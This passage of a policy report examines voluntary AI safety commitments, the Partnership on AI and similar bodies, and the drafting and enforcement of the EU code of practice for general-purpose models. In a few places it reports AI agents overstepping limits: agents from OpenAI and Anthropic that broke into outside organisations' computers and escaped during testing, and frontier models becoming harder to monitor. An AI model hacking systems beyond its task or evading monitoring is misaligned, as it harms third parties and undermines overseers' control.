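Two more joint texts followed within ten weeks. On 9 November, leaders of nine governments and nine companies signed a text the press called the Paris Call, according to the list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX or the US government.

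The Paris text covers more than the White House accord. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments made promises too, including safe channels for whistleblowers. But the text sets no dates, and under its key promise on outside testing, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices". A company that rarely lets evaluators in could argue that it already complies.

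The Dumfries House Principles of early December are looser still. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles commit them to AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Without a test for "honest", it would also be hard to show that a company had broken them.

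### Which promises do companies keep?

| Promise | Who drafted it | What an outsider can check | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | White House and companies | Whatever companies chose to publish | Evidence for 53% of indicators on average |
| Seoul, 2024 | Governments and companies | Whether a framework exists | At most 12 of 20 signatories by November 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | Changes to the policy | Withdrawn in 2026 |
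| Joint Commitment, 2026 | Zuckerberg, with others | Teams, auditors and committees, by set dates | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Governments and companies | Very little, without dates or tests | Too early to tell |
| Dumfries House, 2026 | Ditchley Foundation | Very little | Too early to tell |

Companies most reliably kept promises that were already in their interest. All sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments described what their models could do, but only two had arrangements to give the government non-public information. Those two had signed agreements with a specific agency, which would notice if the information stopped coming, whereas a promise to the public has no specific recipient to notice if it is broken.

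Companies also seem more likely to keep promises that specify what they must produce and by when. The Seoul commitments called for a document by a certain date, and most of the leading American developers now have one. The quality of the documents varies because nobody had to approve them. The December deadlines in the White House accord could likewise produce six auditors and six committees whose usefulness depends on the powers each company chooses to give them.

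Precise wording makes it easier for outsiders to catch a broken promise, but it does not make a company keep a promise that has become burdensome. Anthropic's promise to pause was more definite than almost anything in the joint texts, but the company could rewrite it instead of breaking it. A company can also keep a vague promise indefinitely without doing much. A good record of kept promises may therefore mean only that a company promised little or changed the wording before it broke a promise.

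There are few cases here, and most involve the same few companies. Large developers have more staff to write frameworks and more reason to worry about their reputations, so their better scores may have little to do with how the promises were worded. Who can change the wording does matter, because a developer can revise its own framework whenever it likes, although laws such as California's now put some limits on ignoring what it has published. An outside body that had to approve revisions could at least make the company defend them before they took effect.

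## What have the Partnership on AI and similar bodies achieved?

A developer that writes its own safety framework can change it later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Multi-stakeholder bodies could make such changes harder by giving civil society groups and academics a say over the text. The Partnership on AI, the best-known of these bodies in AI, has had ten years to change how companies behave.

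### Why give outsiders a seat?

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's classic 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* argues that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can both gain by cooperating. The company complies without a fight, and the regulator overlooks small breaches and spends less on inspections and lawsuits. But cooperation also makes capture easier, because a regulator with the freedom to be flexible can use it to do favours, and outsiders can't object to deals they don't see.

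Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy, which they called "tripartism", adds a public interest group, such as a union in workplace safety, as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. It can then spot a bad deal, argue against it, and sue the company if the other two go ahead anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lenient deal would save a company 10 units. If a group with full access has a 60% chance of exposing and overturning the deal, the deal's expected value drops to 4. A second group with the same chance, working independently, would reduce it to 1.6, so the company would have much less reason to court the regulator.

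It might try to win the group over instead. Ayres and Braithwaite expected this, and wanted other groups to be able to challenge and replace any group that became too friendly. They also accepted that an overzealous group could block a deal that would have benefited everyone.

Tripartism assumes a regulator with legal powers, but multi-stakeholder bodies in AI mostly work without one. A civil society group on such a body has no official files to read and no statute to sue under, so it learns only what the companies choose to share.

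### What would such a body need?

Without a regulator, the body has to give outsiders these powers itself. They need access to facts that companies do not publish, such as failed tests and incident records. They also need a vote on the text, because a group that can only comment may appear to endorse a document it dislikes. Finally, they need funding from outside the companies, since a small charity can rarely afford to send an engineer to twenty drafting meetings.

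Members need duties specific enough that a breach can be identified. Someone other than the member has to check compliance, and a breach has to have consequences, such as a published finding, suspension or expulsion. A body without these powers can still be a useful place to talk, but it cannot do the job Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

### Who belongs to the Partnership on AI, and who votes?

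Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined them a few months later. These companies provided its first multi-year grants. By October 2025 the Partnership had more than 140 partner organisations in 17 countries.

Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as partners, but not Anthropic or xAI. It also lists persistent critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute. One partner, the Korea AI Safety Institute, is a government body that evaluates models.

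According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require equal numbers of board members from companies and non-profits. The board approves the overall strategy and admits new partners. Directors do not decide the content or outcome of individual projects, a rule meant to stop companies from dictating research that might hurt their profits. It also prevents non-profit directors from using their half of the votes to toughen a particular document.

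With equal numbers, neither the companies nor the non-profits can pass anything that the whole of the other group opposes. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, reports 19 voting members and lists 18 directors besides the chief executive, who may hold the nineteenth vote and could then break a tie. Outside AI, the *Governance Charter* of the Global Network Initiative, a body for technology companies and human rights groups, shares out the votes of empty seats within each group, so a vacancy does not upset the balance.

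The division between company and non-profit seats is also only a rough guide to whose interests a director represents. Tax records in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* list Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as a director in 2017. He worked at the time for OpenAI, which was still purely a non-profit, so a leading AI laboratory held one of the six non-profit seats. The chair has stayed with the companies. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft held the position until at least 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple holds it now.

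### Where does the money come from?

The founders' early grants gave the Partnership a reserve, which it then spent for five years. These are the figures from its tax filings, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
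| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

Contributions made up 93% of the Partnership's revenue in 2024, and most of the rest was rent. The filings do not name the donors, but the 2024 return includes the total that large donors gave over five years beyond a threshold of 2% of the Partnership's total support, or about $700,000 per donor. From 2020 to 2024 this excess came to $15.0 million, or 45% of all contributions. The large donors' full share was higher, because the excess leaves out the first $700,000 from each. Some of these donors may be foundations.

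The Partnership on AI gets 53% of its revenue from companies and 47% from philanthropy, according to its 2025 annual report. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a grant of $750,000 over about three years. Humanity AI, a pooled fund, gave another $500,000, which Partnership on AI (2026) announced in May.

Under the Partnership's rules, "primary" corporate funding always goes to general operations, and companies cannot earmark it for a project. This makes it harder for a company to pay for a particular conclusion. But a company can still leave if it dislikes the conclusions, and the Partnership's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered only about ten months of spending. The rule also covers only "primary" funding, which leaves room for other gifts. In December 2024 the Partnership and Microsoft launched a fund to support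 a new group of AI experts, according to Partnership on AI's *Workstream*.

### The synthetic media framework

Synthetic media are images, audio and video generated or altered with AI. In February 2023 the Partnership published *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for people who build the tools, create the content or distribute it. Under the framework, they should avoid the harmful uses it lists, seek consent from people whose likeness they use, and disclose that content is synthetic. Disclosure can be "direct", such as a visible label, or "indirect", such as a watermark that software can detect.

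The Partnership wrote the framework in consultation with more than 50 organisations, MIT Technology Review reported. The first ten to sign up were Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and the human rights group WITNESS. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later. Outsiders cannot easily tell which comments changed the draft or which proposals the companies rejected, because the final text contains only what the Partnership settled on.

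Supporters also agreed to provide case studies of how they applied the framework. Claire Leibowicz and Christian Cardona, who worked at the Partnership, discussed the first eleven in *From Principles to Practices* (2024). In one, the BBC used AI to replace people's faces in a documentary about alcoholism, so that viewers could see their expressions without learning who they were. In another, CBC considered using AI to conceal a news source's identity but decided against it.

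Two public broadcasters used the same framework and made opposite decisions. Their circumstances differed, so both may have been right, but the example suggests that the framework helps people think through a decision more than it determines the result.

A later case study covers Meta's "Made with AI" image labels. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs with minor edits, and Meta changed it to "AI info". Other platforms can learn from this account, which Meta might not have written without the Partnership.

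But each organisation chose its own case and described its own conduct, and nobody checked how often it followed the framework the rest of the time. An outsider can test this by posting AI-generated content and counting how many posts get labelled. The publication Indicator did so in 2025 with about 500 posts on several large platforms, including TikTok and Instagram, and found that the platforms had correctly labelled only about 30%. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, both support the framework.

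Labelling also scored best among the White House promises in the study by Wang and colleagues. The Partnership's framework came out five months before that promise and may have contributed to it. But Adobe, Microsoft and others had been working on a technical standard for marking the origin of content since 2021, so companies might have started labelling without the framework.

### The 2023 guidance on releasing models

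The Partnership's guidance on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, is closer to the concerns of frontier safety. The Partnership published it in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. A developer selects one of three levels of capability and one of four types of release, such as publishing the weights or offering access through an online service, and gets a list of recommended practices for that combination. For the most capable models, the guidance recommends that developers start with staged releases and restricted access, and consider open release only once they are confident that the risks are manageable.

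Partnership staff developed the guidance with a working group from companies, universities and civil society, then invited public comments on the first version. In 2024 the Partnership followed up with a report on openly released models, based on a workshop with GitHub, a code-hosting platform that Microsoft owns. The report extended the discussion from developers to those who host and adapt their models. This filled a gap, though it is unclear how much the public comments contributed.

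The guidance came out without a list of companies that had promised to follow it, so its adoption is even harder to measure than that of the synthetic media framework, which has named supporters and case studies.

Meta's conduct shows how little force the guidance had. In July 2024 Meta, whose head of AI research sat on the Partnership's board, published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and called it a "frontier-level" model. That appears to conflict with the advice to begin with restricted access. Meta could reply that the guidance's top category covers only models that significantly advance the state of the art, and that its rivals already had comparable models. Both readings are defensible, but nobody at the Partnership had the authority to decide between them, and Meta would have faced no penalty even if it had been found in breach.

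### Why Access Now resigned

The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, the group wrote that it had learned from other members, but that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" to play. It also wrote that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

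Access Now also objected to the Partnership's documents, which it considered of little use to a group with firm positions because members disagreed so widely. It wanted human rights impact assessments and a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support such a ban, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

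That complaint is partly about the need for consensus. Several of the Partnership's founders sold facial recognition, so a text that everyone could accept was unlikely to ban it. The Partnership could be firmer when its members had less at stake. For example, the founding companies did not depend on selling the software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2019 the Partnership published a report that listed ten requirements for such tools and found that most were unmet.

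Some companies did restrict facial recognition in 2020, four months before Access Now resigned. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. The immediate cause was public pressure during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. All three had helped found the Partnership, but years of discussion there had not led them to adopt these restrictions.

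The Partnership says its partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. This answers a charge that funders control it, but not Access Now's complaint that companies took part and then carried on as before. To answer that, the Partnership would need examples of companies that gave up something they wanted because of its work.

### What has changed since?

In October 2025 the Partnership on AI created the SAIGE Council, an advisory group of researchers and other experts meant to keep its work independent and rigorous. That December the Partnership named the 18 members of a new European Steering Committee. Three work for Google DeepMind, Amazon and OpenAI. Others come from the Future of Life Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla, the BBC, Ingka Group (which runs most IKEA stores) and a law firm.

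The committee will advise on strategy and work on subjects such as auditing and the EU's code of practice. It gives civil society more opportunities to be heard, which responds to part of Access Now's criticism. But it cannot require Google DeepMind or OpenAI to do anything.

Peter Van Dyck, the law firm's representative, said the Partnership offers "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which he called critical for advising clients. If he is right, membership is valuable even to organisations that do not plan to change their conduct.

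The Partnership has also gained a place in international talks. On 6 and 7 July 2026, Geneva hosted the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation (United Nations, 2026). The Partnership's chief executive co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) called for closer links between the UN's scientific panel and national testing institutes, and for more open research.

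More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Finlay's role suggests that the organisers saw the Partnership as a credible convenor. The role gave her some influence over what governments discussed, but none over how developers test their models. She also complained that officials must decide with limited transparency and few verified measurements. Some of the Partnership's own members could help by publishing more of their test results.

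### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as safety testing, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

The agreement covers some of the sensitive facts that outsiders would need, and members may be willing to share them because no outsiders are present. If one company finds a way to get past a model's safeguards, a quick private warning could help the others fix the same weakness. But the public cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged, what the others did in response, or whether any company held something back.

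Civil society groups have seats at the Partnership on AI but get little confidential information there. The Forum may handle such information but has no seats for civil society. So far, outsiders have learned the most about a developer's internal work outside both bodies, through access that METR negotiated separately with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Tests that rivals can check

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies, universities and non-profits, maintains standard tests, called benchmarks, for comparing AI systems. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies that submit MLPerf results must follow detailed rules. Competitors can examine each other's submissions before publication, and MLCommons can reject results that break the rules.

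This check carries a real penalty, even though companies pay for much of the work. It is effective because chip makers use the results in their marketing, so a company that catches a rival exaggerating protects its own sales. Safety results may not give competitors the same reason to inspect each other's work unless customers start choosing models on the basis of safety.

In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to harmful requests. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps about 12,000 test prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. The test uses other AI models to judge the answers and grades each system from "Poor" to "Excellent".

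Most of the grades compare a system with a reference system built from existing models. A system rated "Good" gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference. If the reference system failed on 2% of the prompts, a "Good" system could fail on 1% to 3%, or 120 to 360 of the 12,000 prompts. Customers can use the grades to compare products, but a "Good" grade does not show that the failure rate is acceptable. That depends on how much risk the public should bear, which MLCommons has no special authority to decide.

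AILuminate also provides little information about the dangers that worry frontier safety researchers most. It consists of single prompts, so it cannot show whether an AI agent would break into other computers during a long task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The body behind AILuminate can check results rigorously, but so far it has done so mainly for questions that are easier to measure.

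### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open source projects, announced the newest of these bodies, the Appia Foundation, on 17 June 2026. Appia aims to turn international standards, many of them abstract, into criteria that an assessor can use to check a particular model or product. Its 13 initial members are all companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard.

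Appia's plan relies on "evidence pass-through". If a developer shows that its model meets a security criterion, a bank that builds a loan assistant on that model could reuse the developer's evidence and assess only the parts it added. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in the developer's evidence could spread to every product built on the model.

Appia Foundation's members write the specifications in working groups, according to its *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain*. Appia says it will form an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but the drafting has already begun. Appia encourages companies to join early for "the chance to influence the criteria while they are still taking form". Civil society groups would also benefit from being involved early, but an advisory board would not give them a vote.

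Some members have a commercial interest in rigorous criteria. Armilla AI, for example, insures AI systems and stands to lose money if it misjudges the risks. Others sell assessments or compliance tools. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a testing and certification group, says it is helping to shape the framework, which could bring it business. These interests don't make the specifications bad, but the people who may be affected by an unsafe system have no comparable place in the drafting.

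Appia claims no regulatory authority, and meeting its specifications does not by itself prove compliance with the law. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia as part of a "missing trust layer" through which third parties would check conformity with standards. These checks will have force only if customers, insurers or governments start to require them.

| Body | Who decides | Outsiders' access to private information | Independent money | Duties on members | Checks | Penalties |
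|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Board with equal company and non-profit seats; staff manage the drafting | Whatever partners choose to share | 47% from philanthropy | Contributions from companies; case studies from framework supporters | None on compliance with its guidance | None for ignoring its guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | None | Little; members fund it | Some information sharing between members | None that the public can see | None that the public can see |
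| MLCommons | Members, many of them companies | Test results, but not company records | Limited; members pay much of the cost | Follow the rules when submitting results | Review by competitors; centrally run safety tests | Rejection of results |
| Appia Foundation | Member companies | None so far | None announced | Not yet clear | Planned criteria for outside assessors | None announced |

### Influence on practice and control of conduct

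The Partnership's clearest achievements are in vocabulary and practice. It gave people who work on synthetic media a collection of worked cases and shared terms, such as direct and indirect disclosure. A common term for a safeguard makes it easier to write a law that requires it. The Partnership also gave civil society groups regular contact with companies that might otherwise have ignored them. These are useful achievements for a body with 28 employees and a budget of about $8 million.

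A body controls a company's conduct when the company does something costly because the body requires it, or stops something profitable because the body objects. The public record contains no clear example of the Partnership or the Frontier Model Forum doing this. It may have happened in private, since a company could drop a risky feature after a working group meeting and never mention it.

Comparing members with other companies doesn't show whether membership makes a difference. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in summer 2026. The three linked to the Partnership (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) averaged 1.87 out of 4.3, and the other six averaged 0.98. But Anthropic, which is not a partner, had the highest score. The three partners are also large American companies or their subsidiaries, with more staff and more public scrutiny than most of the others, and their size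 could explain the whole difference.

Better evidence would start with a record of each company's practices before it joined or endorsed a text. An independent reviewer would then check the same practices a year or two later, both at that company and at similar companies that had done neither. Successive drafts would also help, along with the comments on each and the reasons for rejecting any of those comments. The Partnership could publish these documents without new legal powers. It could also ask every partner that develops models to state publicly which parts of the Partnership's guidance it follows, and name those that refuse to answer.

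Companies might respond by leaving. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already belong to the Partnership, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia, so they could easily move their efforts to whichever body requires the least of them. Any voluntary body faces this problem unless a government or major customers make membership hard to give up. That includes the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

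## What happened when the European Union convened the drafting?

Companies can ignore guidance from a voluntary body like the Partnership on AI because no law backs it. The EU brought together much the same groups to write a code of practice for general-purpose models, but it had already passed the law that the code would explain. It also appointed independent experts to write the text.

### Why the AI Act leaves the detail to later documents

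Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, run adversarial tests on it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

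The Act does not state which evaluations a company must run or how much cybersecurity is adequate. Legislators had practical reasons to leave this open, since they added the duties late and test methods change faster than anyone can amend a statute. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, writes that technology companies fought binding duties, and that negotiators watered most of them down in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. Both explanations may be right.

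The Act required the Commission's AI Office to have a code drawn up within nine months. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the Commission could write common rules itself if the code was inadequate. Companies therefore had a reason to help, since officials might otherwise write the rules without them.

### Who took part, and who wrote the text?

The AI Office invited applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024. They were open to model developers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and other independent experts. Organisations had to be on the EU's register of lobbyists, and developers had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary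 for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory says nearly 400 organisations were approved.

Participants could join any of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them, and companies' internal governance. The groups met online to discuss each draft, and members then had about two weeks to comment in writing.

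The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs from the experts who had applied, selecting them for expertise, independence and ability to do the job. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that independence included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on reducing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group.

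The chairs read the comments and decided what to write. Nobody voted on the wording, so a company could argue against a provision but not block it. At the Partnership on AI, by contrast, the need for broad agreement had made a firm position on facial recognition unlikely.

In each round, the AI Office also invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, which others did not get. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies this by calling developers the "main addressees" of the code. Before the drafting began, an opinion article in Euronews (2024) warned that the workshops would let these companies dominate. It called the independence of the chairs crucial to the credibility of the process.

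### How the text changed

The chairs based the first draft, published in November 2024, partly on 427 responses to a public consultation. They received 354 submissions on that draft and 336 on the second, which came out on 19 December. The third followed on 11 March 2025. The final text was due by 2 May but came out on 10 July.

| Provision | Before the third draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
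| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk that companies must assess | A risk for companies to consider | Not a named risk, but companies must look for other risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation before release | First draft: enough independent testing, where relevant | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with two exceptions |
| Training data from third parties | Companies must check its copyright status | Companies make reasonable efforts to get information | No separate measure |

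The second draft separated systemic risks, which companies had to assess and reduce, from a weaker category of additional risks. Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the weaker category, according to lobby papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The chairs made the change in the third draft.

The companies had a legal argument, because the Act ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a small hiring program can discriminate just as badly as a frontier model. But the Act's definition also mentions foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, so the chairs could have defended either choice. The lobby papers show that the companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but they don't show that the lobbying changed the chairs' minds.

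The final text partly reversed that change. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Discrimination can therefore count as a systemic risk again, but each company is the first to judge whether it does.

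The first draft had also named the automation of AI research as a separate risk, but the final code only lists it among the capabilities companies should consider when looking for risks. That choice matters more now that Anthropic has declared that it meets its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

The provision on outside evaluation became stronger, although a participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted it. The first draft called for independent testing only where it was relevant to assessing the risks or reassuring others. The final text requires it before a release unless the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's full assessment, or the company searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator.

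The company decides whether two models are similarly safe, and it chooses the evaluator. The final text is also narrower than the third draft, because outsiders evaluate the model rather than assess the risks as a whole. After release, companies must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to a version with few safeguards.

Copyright provoked the fiercest lobbying. Early drafts required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft required only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final code dropped the measure. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five copyright measures in the final code, including one that requires companies to respect copyright holders' opt-outs when they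 collect material from the web. The final code also requires technical safeguards against copied output, whereas the third draft required only reasonable efforts to reduce the risk.

The code also replaced some of the Act's vague words with requirements that an official can check. For example, a company must send a first report within five days of learning about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

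### Complaints from both sides

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published their investigation in April 2025, before the final text. They found that 15 US companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, had been invited to the developers' workshops. The AI Office had promised to share minutes of these meetings with all participants, but sources told the two groups that it had not.

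Other participants attended crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on screen and looked them up to find allies. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, officials were by then saying that only minor changes were possible.

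The investigators also questioned the corporate ties of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Accenture had bought Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had several large technology companies as paying members. Sources said the consultants sometimes reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A professor who advised the European Parliament on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict, but can be a political problem.

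The Commission did not reply before the investigation appeared. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two groups took their complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025. The Commission continued to defend the workshops publicly by saying that the code was mainly for developers and that the AI Office was ensuring transparency. According to the Commission's description of the third draft, the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with room to adapt as the technology changed. That explains some of the softer wording, but not why only one side had regular private meetings.

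A sharper complaint came near the end, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few US companies had received exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a non-profit that wants strong enforcement. Regulators may have good reason to talk to companies privately when they need sensitive facts, but giving companies a private look at the draft is harder to justify, because it lets them bargain over wording that their critics have not seen.

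The companies made the opposite complaint. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued in lobby papers that the code went beyond the Act. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

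Google was right that civil society had more participants, but this gave it little power because the chairs were not counting votes. A company with a policy department could also follow every working group, while many charities relied on one or two people. The claim that the code exceeded the law is stronger for some provisions than others. For example, the Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators, though the chairs could reply that evaluations by the company alone would be hard to trust.

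### Who signed?

The companies' best leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Officials wanted the largest developers to sign, and one civil society participant said that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the officials' wish let companies weaken the text by threatening to refuse. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final version, that it would not sign.

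Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI had still not committed to the code the day after its publication. OpenAI and Google later signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists them among 21 full signatories, along with Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta continued to refuse, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

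Meta gained less from refusing to sign than it would have from staying out of a purely voluntary agreement, because the Act still binds it and it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough. Signatories can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but they would then be in Meta's position. A signatory also can't rewrite the code on its own, the way Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. The AI Office reviews the text at least every two years and invites companies to sign the new version.

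### The AI Office starts asking questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative.

In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of released models. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.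 Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. In November the Commission asked for further information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

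The Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release. These agents escaped during testing, so some lawyers argue that the AI Office has no authority over the incidents. According to the Act's preamble, however, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and a research exemption is a poor fit for tests in which agents break into someone else's computers. If the lawyers are right, the code's rules on security and incident reports may not bind companies during testing, when these agents did their damage.

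If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can make a further request and then fine the company. But it has few people to test models itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, found that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes that the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in September. METR used about 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. To do the same at seven companies at once, the AI Office would need 17 or 18 people, nearly half the unit.

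An open letter from The Future Society and other groups urges the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

The EU's simplification package, which member states approved in June 2026, did not change the August start of enforcement for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for these systems were not ready.

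### How the technical standards get written

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write those standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Its current work mainly concerns high-risk systems, not frontier models. If a harmonised standard for general-purpose models follows, it could largely take over the code's role, so how JTC 21 works matters for frontier AI too.

National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send delegations to JTC 21 and nominate experts to its working groups. Companies do not join directly, but many of these experts work for them. In January 2025 the campaigners who later investigated the code reported that 55% of the 143 committee members they had identified came from companies or consultancies.

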